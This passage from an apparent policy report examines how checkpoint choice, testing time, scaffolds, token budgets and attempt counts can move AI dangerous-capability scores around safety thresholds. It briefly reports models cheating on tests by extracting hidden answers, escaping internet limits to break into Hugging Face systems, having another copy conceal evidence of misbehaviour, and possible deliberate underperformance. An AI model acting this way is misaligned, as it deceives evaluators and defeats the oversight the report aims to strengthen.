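| Released | Low reasoning effort | 41% |

The two preview scores come from the same model, so the difference of about 12 points comes from using 172 times as much compute. The drop of about 23 points from the lower preview score to the released o3 at medium effort is harder to explain, because ARC Prize lists several differences that could have contributed. The released o3 was a different model, could process images, had less compute available and had been tuned for chat. The preview had also been trained on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles, whereas OpenAI did not train the released model on them directly.

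Part of the drop came from missing answers. The released o3 returned 93 of 100 answers at medium effort, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, o3 would have reached only 60%.

The figures don't show whether the rest of the drop came from the change of model or from the smaller computing budget. For the preview, each doubling of computing added 1.6 points on average. At that rate, the smaller budget would explain very little of the drop. But the released o3 gained 12 points between low and medium effort, and medium effort cost only about twice as much per task on ARC's harder successor test. If extra computing adds that much at the low end, the smaller budget could explain most of the drop. ARC Prize would have had to run both versions with the same budget to separate the two effects.

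On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the amount of computing used may explain nearly all of the gap between two scores for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% in December, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In April Epoch AI, the institute that runs the test, got about 10% from the released version, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the higher score depended on "aggressive test-time compute settings". According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score in line with Epoch's.

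Although neither test measures danger, the o3 results show that two versions with the same name can perform very differently, and that an outsider may be unable to work out why. If a safety assessment had tested the preview, the scores might have overstated the risk of the released version. That is a safer error than the one in the o1 case, though it could lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

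### Choosing among several checkpoints

A developer that tests several checkpoints can also choose which score to report. Suppose the checkpoints are equally capable and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of ten independent scores is then expected to be about 4.6 points (1.54 standard deviations) below the average.

A few points could decide whether Calder applies extra safeguards, since its threshold for them is 55%. If every checkpoint's true ability corresponds to a score of 57%, the safeguards should apply, but each checkpoint has a 25% chance of scoring below 55% on a single test. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one checkpoint scores below 55%.

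| Checkpoints tested | Expected gap between the average and the lowest score | Chance that at least one scores below 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.7 points | 44% |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 77% |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 95% |
| 20 | 5.6 points | Over 99% |

Whether 3 points is realistic depends on the length of the test and how often the developer repeats it. Suppose Wren has a 90% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of 20 others. It will average 60%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for a single run (√(0.15/40), where 0.15 is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions). The lowest of ten equal checkpoints would then score, on average, about 9 points below that. If Calder ran the test ten times on each checkpoint and averaged the runs, the gap would shrink to about 3 points. SecureBio ran the virology test at least ten times and gave a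 margin of 0.3 points. If that is one standard error, choosing the lowest of ten equal checkpoints would lower the score by about half a point.

Repeating the test doesn't help when the checkpoints really differ. If Calder picks the checkpoint that is weakest in biology, more runs will give a more precise score for a model it doesn't intend to sell.

The best evidence that developers take advantage of this kind of choice comes from Chatbot Arena, a commercial ranking website. Users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the organisers turn the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the organisers let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three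 months of 2025.

To see what this could achieve, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each copy's score had an error margin of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In the team's simulations, the benefit of choosing the best variant grew with the number of variants. The paper gives conflicting figures for this benefit, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

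The Arena case is close to what would happen under a standard that fixed only the tasks. Developers couldn't choose the Arena's questions or voters, but some could choose which variant's score the public saw. They wanted a high score, whereas a developer facing a safety threshold would usually prefer a low one, but picking the lowest of several scores biases the result just as picking the highest does. The study has no before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show displacement. The researchers also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they couldn't say how much Meta gained. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

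Singh and colleagues accept that developers often finish training with several good candidates and have to choose one. They recommend that the site publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Disclosing every score would work for dangerous capability tests too, at least if the developer sent the scores to the regulator, because anyone who knows that a score is the lowest of ten can allow for that.

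When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it was cautious in choosing which checkpoints' scores to use. It tested several snapshots (its word for checkpoints) from different points in training, some with safety training and some helpful-only, as well as the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic counted the scores of every snapshot in its final assessment. Many of the dangerous capability results it published come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

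Anthropic also looked for signs that a snapshot was holding back. Another of its models read 1,000 transcripts from four snapshots, looking for refusals and deliberately poor answers, according to a passage from the company that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

If ten checkpoints are equally capable and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, taking the highest score overstates the model's ability by 4.6 points on average, so some models will get safeguards they don't need. A developer can correct this by testing the top-scoring checkpoint again, because the new score will reflect any real advantage but not the luck that put that checkpoint on top. Taking the highest score also protects only against bad choices among the checkpoints the developer tested, which is one reason to let outsiders pick which ones to test.

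### When late changes are small enough to ignore

Developers can defend testing an early checkpoint by arguing that late changes are small. This is often plausible, because the last weeks of post-training usually leave the pretrained model's knowledge largely intact. Repeating months of expert work for every adjustment to the model's tone would also be a waste. The defence is strongest when the testers fine-tuned the early checkpoint to follow instructions and use tools as well as the finished model does. The developer's late training may then have added little that the testers hadn't already brought out.

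But "small" has to refer to the effect on the dangerous capability, and the amount of training is a poor guide to that. A little extra training could fix most of a model's tool errors, while much more might only make it more polite. A developer that relies on the defence should at least state what it changed after the tests.

The developer should also test both versions in the same way. OpenAI did this in part with o3. It says it ran tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then repeated the automated ones on the launch candidates. This is a sensible compromise, since automated tests are much easier to repeat than studies with human experts. If the automated tests show no change, the developer can argue that the results of the human studies still apply. That argument depends on how well the automated tests detect changes. Multiple-choice questions may miss an improvement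 in tool use, and a test on which the earlier checkpoint already scored nearly 100% leaves little room to show improvement.

A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough either, because a short test will often miss a real difference. If the March and April copies of Wren get the same score in one run each of the 40-question test, which has a standard deviation of 6 points, the April copy could still be as much as 14 points better, using the usual 95% limit. That is more than Calder's five-point safety margin would cover. Ten runs of each copy would reduce the limit to about 4.5 points, which is within the margin.

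None of this would be difficult for Calder, which has both copies of Wren and has already written the questions. It would need to finish training the April copy early enough to run the questions on it before the launch.

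## When the testing happens

Calder's schedule determines whether it has time to retest the April copy, and a standard for tasks and elicitation would leave most of that schedule up to Calder. The company decides when its staff start using the model, how long before launch the testing begins, how many days the testers get, and when the report goes out. Giving testers too few days can change the result, because they may miss a capability they would have found with two more weeks. The other dates mostly affect what anyone can still do about the result.

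### Dates the EU Code sets and dates it leaves open

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer choose what triggers lighter tests. Under Measure 1.2, the trigger points can be based on dates, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, or what tools and computing power the model can use. The developer must describe and justify its choice in its framework. The lighter tests need not follow Appendix 3, so its rules on elicitation, outside evaluators and testing time don't apply to them. Depending on what these tests find, the developer must widen or deepen its assessment, or bring forward the full assessment required before launch, so a weak light test can delay stronger testing.

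| Event | What the EU Code requires | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests | Trigger points, with a justification | Which events or quantities count, and how far apart they are |
| Internal use | A judgement that the risk is acceptable | When use begins, and how much testing supports the judgement |
| Full assessment | Completion before the model goes on the market | When it starts, and how long before launch it ends |
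| Testing time | Enough time to do the work, with "at least 20 business days" as the example for most cases | Whether its own case needs less |
| Full report to the AI Office | Delivery by launch, or up to 15 business days later on conditions | Whether to seek the extra days |
| Public summary | Publication where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The date |

The spacing of trigger points limits how much a model can improve between tests. Suppose the biology score of Calder's next model rises six points each time its training compute doubles, and Calder's framework calls for a test at every fourfold increase. Just before the next test, the model could score almost 12 points above its last result, but Calder's safety margin is five points. To keep the untested gain within that margin, Calder would have to test at about every 1.8-fold increase (2^(5/6)).

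A trigger based only on training compute would also miss improvements that need little training, such as a new tool or more time to reason. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, has published a list of moments that call for testing. Some are outside the developer's control, such as another company's release of better software for running AI agents.

### How many days testers get

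In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, and quotes the word "reckless" from one of them.

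OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete later asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated safety framework.

OpenAI's reply is only a partial answer. Software can run thousands of questions overnight, so a shorter testing period doesn't have to mean fewer automated tests. But automation does much less to shorten a study in which novices attempt laboratory work.

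The contrast between months and days may also be overstated. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, but did not state how long they had access. METR had at least 15 days to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini, so only some testers were limited to a few days.

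The table shows some of the figures that miclchen collected. CAISI is AISI's counterpart in the US government.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
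| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, six of them weekdays |

None of these periods reaches 20 business days, and the three from 2026 are all less than half that. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke the EU Code, which gives 20 days as an example and lets a developer argue that less was adequate. The developers' own teams may also have had longer. But AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, also says that substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days.

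There is little public information about how long testers had access to models in 2026. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in June, it listed the versions it had received but not how many days it had them. The British government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

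### What testers miss when time is short

Outside testers given three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can use existing question sets and basic prompting, but usually lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model, or rerun failed tests.

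An invented example shows how much the timing of testing could matter. A model fails 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and 30 of those failures come from faults in the test, such as a broken tool. Three testers each need a day to diagnose one failure and rerun the task.

| Working days | Failures checked | Expected score after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 3 | 9 | 44.5% |
| 5 | 15 | 47.5% |
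| 20 | 60 | 70% |

The model and the tasks are the same in every row. A bigger team could do the checking faster, so a rule about days does little unless it also covers staffing. The EU Code also asks for adequate staffing, but it lets the developer rely on outside evaluators' own assurance that they have enough people.

More checking can also lower a score, because undetected cheating looks like success. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

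When testing time is short, testers sometimes have to report no result to be honest. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it would have needed a significant amount of time to develop further experiments. Withholding an assessment was more informative than reporting a clean result from unsuitable tests would have been.

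### Early tests and late tests

If the launch date doesn't move, a longer test means that developers must hand over an earlier checkpoint. Suppose Calder wants five working days between the results and the launch. If the test takes three working days, Calder can hand over a checkpoint eight working days before launch. If it takes 20, Calder must do so 25 working days before, and the testers' copy misses more than three extra weeks of training. A rule that fixes the length of testing could therefore push developers towards older checkpoints, even if they don't want to lower the score. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change significantly during a 20-day test.

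Testers can avoid some of this problem if they receive new checkpoints as they work. OpenAI gave outside testers a series of GPT-4o snapshots starting in early March 2024, about two and a half months before it launched the model. With this kind of access, testers can run slow tests on an early snapshot and repeat the quick ones on later snapshots. This takes more of everyone's time, but testers don't have to choose between running a long test and testing a recent model.

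The main argument for starting early is that acting on a worrying result is then less likely to delay the launch. If extra safeguards take two weeks to build, a result that arrives eight weeks before launch need not delay it, but one that arrives the day before delays it by two weeks. Calder launched Wren late for this reason.

Early testing may also make developers less inclined to skew the result. In the cost model, using three open choices to lower the score by 12 points exposed Calder to 48 units of scrutiny. Suppose that staying below the threshold is worth 80 just before launch, and that 40 of that comes from avoiding a delay. Eight weeks earlier, the safeguards would cause no delay, so staying below would be worth only 40, too little to justify 48 units of scrutiny.

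A developer that sets its own trigger points for testing can choose to test early because the unfinished model will score low. Repeating the automated tests on the release candidate, as OpenAI did with o3, helps guard against this if the developer leaves enough time to run them and act on the results.

Developers can have little time to act on test results before launch. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later, on 7 August. Six days may be enough to tighten a filter or postpone a launch, but it is hardly enough to retrain a model. The EU Code requires the full assessment to end before launch but sets no minimum gap between the two.

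### When the report arrives

A late report limits who can act on its finding before the public gets the model. Under the EU Code, the full report is due when a model goes on the market, so the AI Office has no guaranteed time to read it beforehand.

Measure 7.7 allows the report to arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release, detail the safety margin, and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape. It need not include the full test results, the scoring methods, the random samples or the outside evaluators' reports, so for about three weeks the AI Office may have the developer's argument without most of the evidence for it.

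Those weeks matter more when a company publishes the model's weights, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still add a filter or withdraw the model after release.

A launch can also have more than one date. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI released the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request, and planned to release it generally in the following weeks. METR published its findings on the day the preview began, and OpenAI said it would continue testing during the preview. At the general launch, OpenAI described the preceding tests as its "most extensive evaluation period yet".

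A staged launch like this gives outsiders time to read a report while few people have the model. But it would do harm if the developer decided that the preview didn't count as a release and left the full assessment until after the preview.

Developers can also affect when outsiders publish. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it says the review did not change its conclusions. Under the EU Code, a developer may normally delay publication of independent tests of models already on the market for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

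### Models in use before they have a launch date

Rules that set testing deadlines by counting back from a launch don't help with a model that has no launch date. A developer's staff may already be using such a model heavily to write code and run experiments, often giving it access to the company's systems.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but could not query the model involved. An assessment due before launch could have come too late to prevent the break-in. Because the break-in happened during a test, even early tests need a secure environment.

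The EU Code partly covers internal use. A developer may use a model, even internally, only if it judges the risks acceptable. But since the full assessment isn't due until the model goes on the market, that judgement can rest on the lighter tests. The developer's later report to the AI Office must describe how the model has been used, but by then internal use may have gone on for months.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers' frameworks must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and how they review their assessments before deciding to use a model inside the company "extensively," a term the law does not define.

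These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies and communicates in writing. The schedule doesn't depend on a model's release, so the duty applies even to a model that never reaches the market.

Three months between summaries can be long enough for a developer to start using a model internally and then launch it. If Calder sent a summary on 1 July, gave its staff a new model on 2 July and launched it on 20 September, the next regular summary would not arrive until 1 October. The law mentions written updates "as appropriate", which could close the gap if the developer considers one appropriate. A summary also describes assessments the developer has already made, and the provision on summaries sets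 no deadline for making them. The public won't see the summaries. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill made them confidential and removed the assessments from its public disclosure requirements.

Requiring a full assessment before any employee uses a model would be impractical, because engineers have to run a model to develop it. Internal use can also reveal things that a test misses. METR praised OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol closely enough to find incidents, and for sharing them. In some of these incidents, the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of its misbehaviour. METR could take them into account only because people had already used the model inside OpenAI.

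A more workable rule would tie testing to the permissions a model is given. A developer could run light tests before giving a model internet access, and a full assessment before letting it change important code without supervision or making it available to the whole company. The most thorough testing would then come before the riskiest use, regardless of the launch date.

Outsiders could also choose some of the dates. Charnock, Williams and colleagues consider assessments at the developer's invitation, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced, although they would prefer assessors to be there continuously. A developer can prepare for a scheduled visit, for instance by pausing its riskiest work that week, but it has much less chance to prepare for an unannounced one.

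## Which scaffolding, tools and computing budget count

Once Calder's testers have a checkpoint and a start date, they must choose the software to put around the model. A rule can require strong elicitation and still let them choose settings that change a score by more than 30 points.

### From text to actions

A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to turn that text into actions. In a hacking exercise, the scaffold sends Wren a description of the target and a list of available tools. Wren replies with a command, perhaps to look for open connections on a network. The scaffold runs the command on a test computer, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to Wren for the next command. This continues until Wren submits an answer or reaches a limit. The simplest such loop is ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

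The tools a model is given determine what it can do during a test. In one experiment reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model could run its own code while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. It wrote a maze solver for one game, then added a program that modelled the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

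The scaffold also limits how much the model can read and write during a run. Testers count this in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and end the run when the model has used up its token budget. The model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the scaffold may delete the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which engineers call compaction. If Wren loses its record of the passwords it has tried, it may waste much of its budget trying them again.

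### Attackers and products as yardsticks

Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code gives computing, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as examples of what a developer can adapt, but it sets no values for them. The developer's testing must at least match both what the relevant misusers could get out of the model and how the developer expects people to use it.

The first comparison depends on which misuser the developer has in mind, and Calder could choose either a hobbyist with $200 or a criminal group with $50,000. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, the hobbyist could afford 20 runs and the group 5,000. If an attack works in 1% of independent runs, the hobbyist has an 18% chance of at least one success and the group is almost certain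 of one.

The Code's rules on protecting a model's weights from theft describe an attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. But Appendix 3.2 doesn't say whether to assume the same attacker when testing what the model can do.

Unskilled attackers can benefit from a large token budget, which weakens a developer's case for using a small one to represent them in tests. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models on two simulated networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Getting this improvement took money for the extra tokens but no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

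A developer can establish expected use partly from what it knows about its own products. The Code also includes products that the developer is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models. But products can change when a model launches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced an update to the harness of Codex, its coding product, alongside the new model. Testers who had worked with the old harness would have tested the model in a setup that customers were about to stop using. Tools that a developer adds after launch also raise the question of whether the updated model needs a new assessment.

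### One attempt or twelve

The pass@5 formula also works for other numbers of tries. The table applies it to a model that has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent try.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

The larger numbers of attempts all come from real assessments. Besides Anthropic's pass@5 results, the Future of Life Institute recorded 12 attempts on hacking challenges for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 10 to 50 on hacking tests for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a standard prescribed the task and a 50% threshold but not the number of attempts, the model in the example would pass with five attempts and fail with 12, so the developer's choice could decide the result.

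The formula applies to a single task, so applying it to an average over many tasks can mislead. A score of 10% could mean that the model solves each task one time in ten, or that it solves a tenth of the tasks every time and never solves the others. In the second case, 12 attempts would still give 10%. A regulator can tell the two apart only if the developer reports how often the model solved each task.

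Calculating a single-attempt score from a multi-attempt score is just as uncertain. Willison wrote on his blog that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of figuring out how compiled software works. If the attempts were independent, Astra's average score on a single attempt could have been anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of knowing which attempt worked. Models could submit up to 999 answers in a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submissions added 25 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. Without that feedback they added only nine, even though any correct answer submitted along the way earned credit.

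Testers should probably allow more attempts in some fields than in others. A hacker looking for a flaw in downloaded software can try thousands of times in private and will know at once when an attack works. Failed attempts on a live network, however, may alert its defenders. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may need weeks to discover a mistake, so one successful written answer out of 12 is weaker evidence of what that person could do.

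### How much a bigger token budget adds

Success rates on hacking tasks kept rising as AISI and Irregular raised the computing budget. Models failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with 10 million tokens but solved them when allowed up to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

To show why this matters for thresholds, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, it adds about 5.4 percentage points, and the model would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens. A developer with a budget of 10 million would truthfully report that the model was below the threshold.

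A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimates the longest hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has at least an 80% chance of completing. For the strongest models, that length rose from about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

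Exceeding the budget that evaluators normally use improves results much less on other kinds of test than on hacking tests. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measured the improvement on five tests outside hacking. They gave six models the same ReAct-style scaffold and ran each task ten times, with feedback on whether the answers were correct in half of the runs.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain |
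|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. Scores on medical questions rose almost not at all with a budget about 600 times as large. Not every biology test necessarily needs an enormous budget, though the results from Humanity's Last Exam show that written questions can benefit.

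For hacking, the researchers used data AISI had collected separately. All ten models in that part of the study were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their final scores are minimum estimates. On simulated networks, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, a newer checkpoint of the same model levelled off at a high score before that limit. The budget a test needs can therefore differ even between two checkpoints of the same model.

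Newer models also tend to gain more from a large computing budget than older ones, which could distort the EU Code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models. For this test, the developer compares the new model with a reference model using "light-weight benchmarks". The new model might score no higher than the reference model with a small budget, even though it would score clearly higher with a large budget.

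### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Context management produced an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out as it plays. The score depends on how few moves the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on these games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI that keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

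| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort. A bigger budget can't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter cost less at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

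OpenAI had found the likely reason two months earlier, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages.

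Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so about 37 of the apparent 92 points of improvement came from the change of harness. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had made the same comparison.

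Although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, it requires a model to remember what it has learned about an unfamiliar system, as a long cyberattack does. A harness that discards the model's reasoning could therefore hide much of its hacking ability.

### Comparisons that hold the questions fixed

The ARC results concern one company's models and one kind of game. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before carrying it out. The questions and scoring were the same for all of them, and each model got three attempts per question with extended reasoning switched off.

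The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the gap reflects tools as well as the structure of the loop. A software fault stopped many of the Opus runs. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and counting them as wrong answers would halve it to 14. Calder's refusals posed the same problem of how to score a missing answer.

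The other two scaffolds had identical tools, but the choice between them still mattered for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the five, did clearly worse on the easier questions when it had to plan everything first. GPT-5.5 varied by only four to six points across all three scaffolds. The results for Opus contradict Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, so regulators can't count on this dependence disappearing as models improve.

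The best evidence that scaffolds often make little difference is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study with 60,112 scored evaluations. Six models answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and the scoring was automatic and blind to the set-up. On average, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered measured safety by less than one point. The third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model and then combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

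Map-reduce had an effect largely because it usually left out the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions, so most of the copies had to answer without them. A standard could therefore prescribe a question's exact wording without controlling what the model reads.

The averages also hid large differences between models. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 look 16.8 points less safe and Llama 4 look 18.8 points safer. Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and this kind of flattery, none of which is a dangerous capability. Many of the questions needed only one answer, which gives a scaffold less to do than a long hacking exercise would.

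Two good scaffolds can give similar results on long tasks too. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the companies' own coding products did not perform statistically significantly better than METR's default scaffolds. When METR resampled its results for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code came out ahead only 50.7% of the time. But METR had put work into its defaults. According to Starace, it had spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two earlier models.

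Scaffolds with similar success rates can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by no more than eight points, but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. This mainly affects the cost of testing when the token budget is generous, but under a tight budget an inefficient scaffold could run out of tokens on tasks it would otherwise have solved. A standard that fixes only the token budget may therefore still let the choice of scaffold determine the score.

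### What developers disclose

Readers of a system card often can't tell which of these settings a developer used. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI said that it had applied scaffolding, prompting and special training where relevant, but the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI did not specify which tests had used each. Google DeepMind gave more detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests on machine-learning research, where it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both add up to about 32 hours, but the shorter runs allow more attempts, while the longer runs give the model more time to recover from mistakes.

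The institute's entry on elicitation was "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These developers may have elicited their models' capabilities well without describing how, but a regulator with only the published reports couldn't tell.

Outside testers may have to rely on the developer as well. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and expected capabilities. More recent documents still have gaps. Two Stanford researchers quoted by The Next Web found "barely any details" in Astra's system card about an internal test of false statements. The card did not even give the number of questions.

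Tests of a helpful-only model also omit fine-tuning for a specific danger, such as designing a pathogen. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should test models with such training because this shows the worst case. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and its public reports left it unclear whether it had done it. The EU Code lists fine-tuning as an example of elicitation, but a developer can argue that the relevant misusers couldn't do it, especially if the developer doesn't release the model's weights.

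### One harness for everyone, or each developer's own

A regulator could require every developer to use the same harness. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness by saying that it puts all models under the same conditions. A fixed harness would also stop a developer from choosing a poor one to keep its score down. But it could seriously underestimate a model that its developer had trained for different software, as happened with both of OpenAI's recent models.

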